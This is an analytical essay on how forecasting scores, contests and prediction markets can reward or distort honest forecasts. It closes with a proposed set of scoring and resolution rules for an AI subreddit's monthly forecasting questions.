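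Bold forecasters also benefit when followers remember their hits and forget their misses. Someone who announces ten unrelated AI breakthroughs as certain, each with a real chance of 10%, has a 65% chance of getting at least one right. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock similarly complains that the media flock to pundits who combine confidence with a powerful story.

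Metaculus rewards popular comments using an h-index of upvotes, so a user who scores 10 has written ten comments with at least ten upvotes each. Its staff chose this measure because counting total upvotes would encourage many weak comments, and averaging upvotes would discourage commenting. The h-index is harder to inflate, but it still measures what readers like, and Metaculus keeps it separate from its accuracy scores.

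### How contests spoil a proper rule

Paying only the winner can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe a contest on a single event between one forecaster who believes it has an 80% chance and another who believes 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely, so a worse forecast makes them four times as likely to win the prize.

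Some contestants choose their forecasts partly by predicting what their rivals will submit. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Landgraf explained afterwards that the winning method modeled rivals' submissions as well as who would win the games.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a contest has only as many possible results as entrants, but each entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

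Their remedy is a weighted lottery. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the one with the better Brier score gains half the gap between their scores. In the example, the person whose true forecast is 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting it honestly and 49.4% by reporting 95%. A lottery on one question is nearly a coin toss, but running one for every question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most makes the best forecaster almost certain to win if there are enough questions. This version rewards honesty only if the questions are independent, which AI questions often aren't.

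Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts beats an average of honest ones, presumably because exaggeration offsets the caution that averaging introduces. A site can get the same benefit by collecting honest forecasts and extremizing them itself, which also lets it control how far they are shifted.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by avoiding hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, works out which ones to avoid. Even someone who knows an event's exact probability q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). A forecaster whose average is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, can therefore protect that average by skipping every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. On a question with a 40% chance, even a perfect forecast scores 0.24 on average, which would worsen their average.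 Readers often most want help with these uncertain questions.

Adding up points instead of averaging them encourages people to forecast on more questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if a site scores people relative to one another, copying the crowd's average is never worse than leaving a question blank. One of them, then among Metaculus's top 50 users, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. According to Astral Codex Ten, many Metaculus questions in 2021 guaranteed points no matter how wrong the forecast was. The rule was still proper, because an honest forecast had the highest expected score on any given question, but it didn't reward people for spending time on the question. Metaculus has since replaced it.

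Competition also gives people a reason to keep information to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the top ten Metaculus forecasters had commented on fewer than a tenth of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said that comments had become rarer because sharing didn't benefit the person who shared, especially in tournaments with prizes. Competition may also lead people to spread false information. In 2017 an apparently fake polling firm reported that the musician Kid Rock was leading a US senator in Michigan. On PredictIt, the price of a contract on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70 by the end of the day.

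Scoring can also reward dishonest forecasts when a question can resolve early. "Will this lab release its model this year?" can resolve "yes" in any month but "no" only at the end of the year. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a release in the first half of the year and a 20% chance in the second half, so the honest forecast in January is 40%. If a site averages each person's scores only over the days before the question resolves, a January forecast that is updated at midyear makes up the whole score if the release comes in the first half, but only half the score otherwise. The January forecast with the best expected score is then 50%.

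Forecasters may also care less about points that arrive years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading user of the site CSET-Foretell on a question about antitrust lawsuits. The user said a "yes" would bring a lot of points, but a "no" could come only in five years, when the points would probably no longer matter.

### Scores that are harder to game

Scoring people relative to others on the same question removes most of the reward for picking easy ones. Metaculus's peer score is 100 times the average gap between a person's log score and everyone else's. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40% and the event happens, their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero. On an easy question everyone forecasts well, so nobody gains much. But because the score depends on the competition, average forecasters look good in a weak community, and someone could raise their own score by entering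 bad forecasts from puppet accounts.

Averaging scores over time reduces the advantage of joining late. In a Metaculus example, a question is open for five days and resolves "yes". One user joins on day two at 40%, moves to 70% on day three and to 80% on day five. The user's daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Someone who entered only the 80% forecast on the last day would average about +14. If a question resolves early, Metaculus counts the remaining scheduled days as zero, which removes the reason to say 50% in the example of the lab's model. However, people with good judgment who don't follow the news every day do badly under daily averaging. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* proposes a statistical model that accounts for when people made each forecast.

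Luck can dominate rankings even when the scoring rule is fair. When Metaculus first ranked users by average peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions. After it set a minimum of 30 questions, users who had answered 30 to 40 led the rankings. Metaculus then added imaginary questions with a score of zero for anyone who had answered fewer than 40. An average of +40 over five questions now becomes +5, while an average of +10 over 40 questions stays at +10.

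Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score. This rewards gambling less than paying only the winner would, but still rewards it to some extent. The average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance, so riskier forecasts can raise the expected prize. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are many independent questions, because the variance then hardly matters. A short tournament on AI, where questions tend to turn out the same way, would reward gambling more.

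A fixed question set avoids several of these problems. Everyone answers the same list by the same date, as in the AI Digest survey, so nobody can choose easy questions or wait for news. It also suits amateurs, who need to answer only once. But the forecasts go out of date, as they did when OpenAI announced o3 partway through that survey.

### Real money, play money and prizes

Scoring forecasts seems to improve them, whatever the reward. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned some to a group in which the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each, and others to a control group in which five people drawn at random won $100 each. The scored group's typical error was about 0.19 standard deviations smaller, and its members spent slightly longer on the survey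 (41 minutes against 37). The 17 superforecasters who took part did better still, and scoring closed only about a third of the gap between them and the control group.

Betting rewards forecasters with profit instead of a score. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, argues that the profit doesn't need to be real money. Over 1,141 markets that resolved between May 2014 and July 2026, Hypermind's prices had a skill score of 45.6% against a flat guess. The table compares Hypermind with the real-money exchanges, using Brier scores from halfway through each market's life.

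| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markets compared | 1,141 | 259 | 183 |
| Brier score on each site's own mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Brier score with Hypermind's mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Share of markets on science, technology and health | 4% | 11% | 20% |

Servan-Schreiber, who founded Hypermind, claims only that the three sites score in the same range, because their questions, dates and time horizons differ. The method may also overstate Hypermind's accuracy. To make the scores comparable, the analysis splits a market with several possible winners into a yes-or-no question for each one. An election with ten candidates then produces nine "no" answers, many of them easy to predict. Only about 46 Hypermind markets covered science, technology and health combined, so the comparison shows little about forecasting AI.

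Hypermind has paid out €72,000 in prizes, so it isn't a pure test of play money either. The result shows that a small prize budget can be enough to get good forecasts, but not that people forecast well without prizes.

Much of the other evidence for play money also comes from Servan-Schreiber. A July 2026 column in Jewish World Review reported that Hypermind's prices were on average 16% better than PredictIt's and 17% better than those of Betfair, a British betting exchange, but over only four events. Servan-Schreiber helped conduct an older comparison, described in Contrary Research's *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail*, which found that the play-money site NewsFutures was as accurate as the real-money site TradeSports on American football in the 2003–2004 season.

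Independent analysts have found it hard to settle whether bigger stakes produce better forecasts. Asterisk examined 5,703 settled markets on Kalshi and Polymarket but could not compare them with Manifold or Metaculus because too few questions overlapped. On Kalshi and Polymarket, markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Mammoth Times' *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026) reports a Vanderbilt study of more than 2,500 election markets, in which PredictIt's contracts were 93% accurate and Polymarket's 67%. PredictIt strictly limited how much each person could bet, so this is some evidence that bigger stakes don't improve forecasts, though the measure is crude. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* found no clear sign that Manifold questions with more forecasts had more accurate prices.

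The fairest test would compare identical questions on both kinds of site. A student proposed such a test on Manifold (2025), which would compare log scores on at least 150 pairs of Polymarket and Manifold questions a week before each resolved. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the student would randomly flip the signs of the pairs' score differences 10,000 times. Manifold's traders gave a 44% chance that Polymarket would score significantly better.

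### Questions that take decades

Real-money markets work worst on long-term questions, which include the AI questions that matter most. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if some event happens within ten years. If savings elsewhere earn 4% a year, a dollar in ten years is worth only 68 cents today. Even someone certain that the event won't happen would pay no more than 68 cents for a bet on "no", so the price of "yes" can stay at 32 cents because nobody can profit by correcting it. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on the money in the contract. Play money has a similar problem, since users would rather spend it on questions that pay out soon. *Scoring Rules* notes that ranking people by profit discourages long-term questions, and that lending traders money to compensate makes the ranking depend heavily on the interest rate on the loans.

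Some outcomes would also make any reward worthless. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee who forecasts whether the firm will go bankrupt and gets paid only if it survives, and who therefore does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy. A question about AI causing human extinction has the same flaw, because forecasters can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, which penalizes anyone who gave it a high probability.

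One response is to score people against a later forecast instead of the outcome. Members might predict in 2026 what the community will say in December 2027 about the chance of human-level AI by 2040. Astral Codex Ten proposes markets on another market's future price, though its purpose is to separate a policy's effects from the conditions that make the policy likely. Scoring against a later forecast gives quick feedback, and it rewards foresight if the later crowd knows more. But if the crowd is just as overexcited in 2027, members will score best by predicting its overexcited forecast. Someone with a large stake could also push the later forecast up or down, which is easy when few people take part.

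Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which splits forecasters with good records into two teams and scores each person on how close they come to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to research the question properly, your best strategy is to do the same. But other strategies are also stable, because if everyone expects a lazy answer from the other team, giving that answer earns the best score.

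In the experiment with 1,284 people, a third group tried to match the forecasts of superforecasters. It was as accurate as the group with Brier scores on the main measure, but slightly worse on a measure covering the whole range of each forecast. Lehmann objects that this didn't really test two teams predicting each other, because the participants were predicting proven experts, whose forecasts they would naturally treat as the nearest thing to the truth.

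The method also discourages people from using knowledge that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all 50 miss it. But if each has a 0.1% chance, there is a 95% chance that all 50 miss it, and using the article will probably lower your score, even though the rarest information is often what a crowd most needs.

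Shared bias is a bigger problem for AI forecasts, because two teams of enthusiasts can predict each other perfectly and both be wrong. The Persuasion Tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the 20% who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well probably understand opposing arguments best. Equally, people with typical opinions may find it easier to guess the typical opinion.

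Ordinary track records don't solve the problem yet either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risks.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and estimate what share of others will give each answer. Answers score higher when they are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a forum's members say that an AI will run a large company by 2040, and their average prediction was that 20% would say so. A "yes" then scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41 and a "no" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so each person expects their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

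This method works only if the group is large, its members start from similar background beliefs and the others answer honestly. Even then, it elicits sincere opinions, which may be wrong.

The experimental evidence is also thin. Most researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works regardless of the scoring method used. In one experiment, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people making real donations gave 44%. When people were told that honest answers would earn more, their hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In a test of a related method, online workers soon learned to agree on false answers that paid more, and workers on flat pay were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed over 25 such methods and does not yet recommend using them.

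A forum would do better to ask about milestones one or two years away and publish its longer-range forecasts without claiming any record of accuracy for them.

### Who decides the answer

Honest forecasts can't be scored reliably if people disagree about what happened. The rules of a question can't anticipate everything, and terms such as "human-level AI" leave more to argue about than an election result does. One option is to name a judge. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming Bostrom makes clear who decides, but it also makes the question partly a forecast of his opinion.

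Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. Voters therefore profit by choosing the answer they expect most others to choose. They usually expect that to be the true answer, because it is the obvious one to agree on.

Polymarket's process for resolving markets by vote went wrong in March 2025, on a market about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The two countries had seemed to reach a deal in February, but voters had decided that it didn't count, and it then fell apart. According to Astral Codex Ten, a group of traders holding "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people would be voting, then repeatedly asked for the market to resolve "yes" because of the February deal. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the company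 thought the answer was "no". Voters normally follow such announcements, but they had no time to switch. Polymarket then changed its opinion to "yes" to match the vote, which ended at 99% for "yes".

Disputes like this are rare. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, and counts this as the only case where the voting system really broke down. Bad rulings would matter more on a forum with 20 AI questions a month, where two would affect a tenth of that month's questions.

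Checking outcomes can also take a lot of work, for example when a question requires testing whether an AI can do a task. Lehmann notes that a proper rule stays proper if each question has only some fixed chance of being scored, so moderators can check a random sample, as long as they don't choose it after seeing the forecasts.

### A specification for an AI subreddit

If the moderators of an AI subreddit want to know whether its forecasts are any good, they first need to decide how many questions are enough. Suppose the members knew every event's exact chance, typically around 30%, and a base-rate forecast was usually off by 15 percentage points. The members' Brier score would be better by 0.15², or 0.0225. By MacKay's formula, they would need about 140 independent questions for that advantage to be as large as the swings luck often produces, and about 290 for an 80% chance of demonstrating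 it. Real members would know less, so they would need at least 300. At 20 questions a month, that would take 15 months.

| Part | Rule for the subreddit | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Moderators post the same 20 for everyone each month. Each has a deadline, a named source, a backup source and a rule for later corrections. Questions about incidents stay open six months longer to catch late reports. | Mostly argument, plus disputes on betting sites |
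| Baselines | Before anyone forecasts, moderators publish a base rate for each yes-or-no question, a trend line for each number and an AI forecaster's answer. | Evidence that crowds can beat 50% and still lose to simpler rules |
| Recording | A form takes each member's probability before showing any others. A bot keeps every forecast, including those that members delete. | An experiment for hiding answers, argument for the permanent record |
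| Scoring | The community gets a Brier score against each baseline, and members get peer scores. Both use the forecasts as they stood a week after posting. There is no prize for first place. | Proof that the Brier score is proper, and a randomized test showing that scoring helps |
| Aggregation | The community forecast is the median. Moderators adopt another rule only if it does better on later questions. | Evidence from earlier crowds of non-experts |
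| Minimum record | Members need 40 resolved questions for a ranking, with zeros filling any gap. The subreddit makes no claim to skill before 300. | Arithmetic, and Metaculus's experience with rankings |
| Conflicts | Members disclose jobs at AI companies, related bets and investments, and whether they asked a chatbot. Nobody who resolves a question may forecast it. | Argument, plus known cases of insider betting and fake polls |

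Moderators can choose questions by asking whether more research would be likely to change a forecast, a test from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). A contested election passes, but a coin flip fails because research doesn't help. "Will OpenAI release a new model this year?" probably fails too, since almost everyone would correctly answer "yes".

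The rule for corrections matters because early benchmark scores often change. Kalshi settled a market on the size of the Oscars audience using the first figure the New York Times published. The Times published a higher figure the next day, and traders who had bet on the correct figure lost. The subreddit could avoid this by waiting two weeks and using the figure that is current then.

The disclosure rule has the weakest support. Insider bets and fake polls show that people sometimes act on their interests, but not that asking members to disclose those interests improves forecasts, and the people with the most to hide are the least likely to answer. Disclosure still lets moderators calculate the community's score with and without members who work at AI companies, to see whether those members improve its forecasts through their knowledge or worsen them through loyalty to their employers.

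The experiments behind the scoring and recording rules used paid volunteers for a few hours, but the subreddit would ask unpaid members to keep answering for over a year, and many would stop. If 100,000 people read the forum and 60 fill in the form every month, the score will measure only those 60 people's forecasts, so the moderators should publish the number of respondents beside it.
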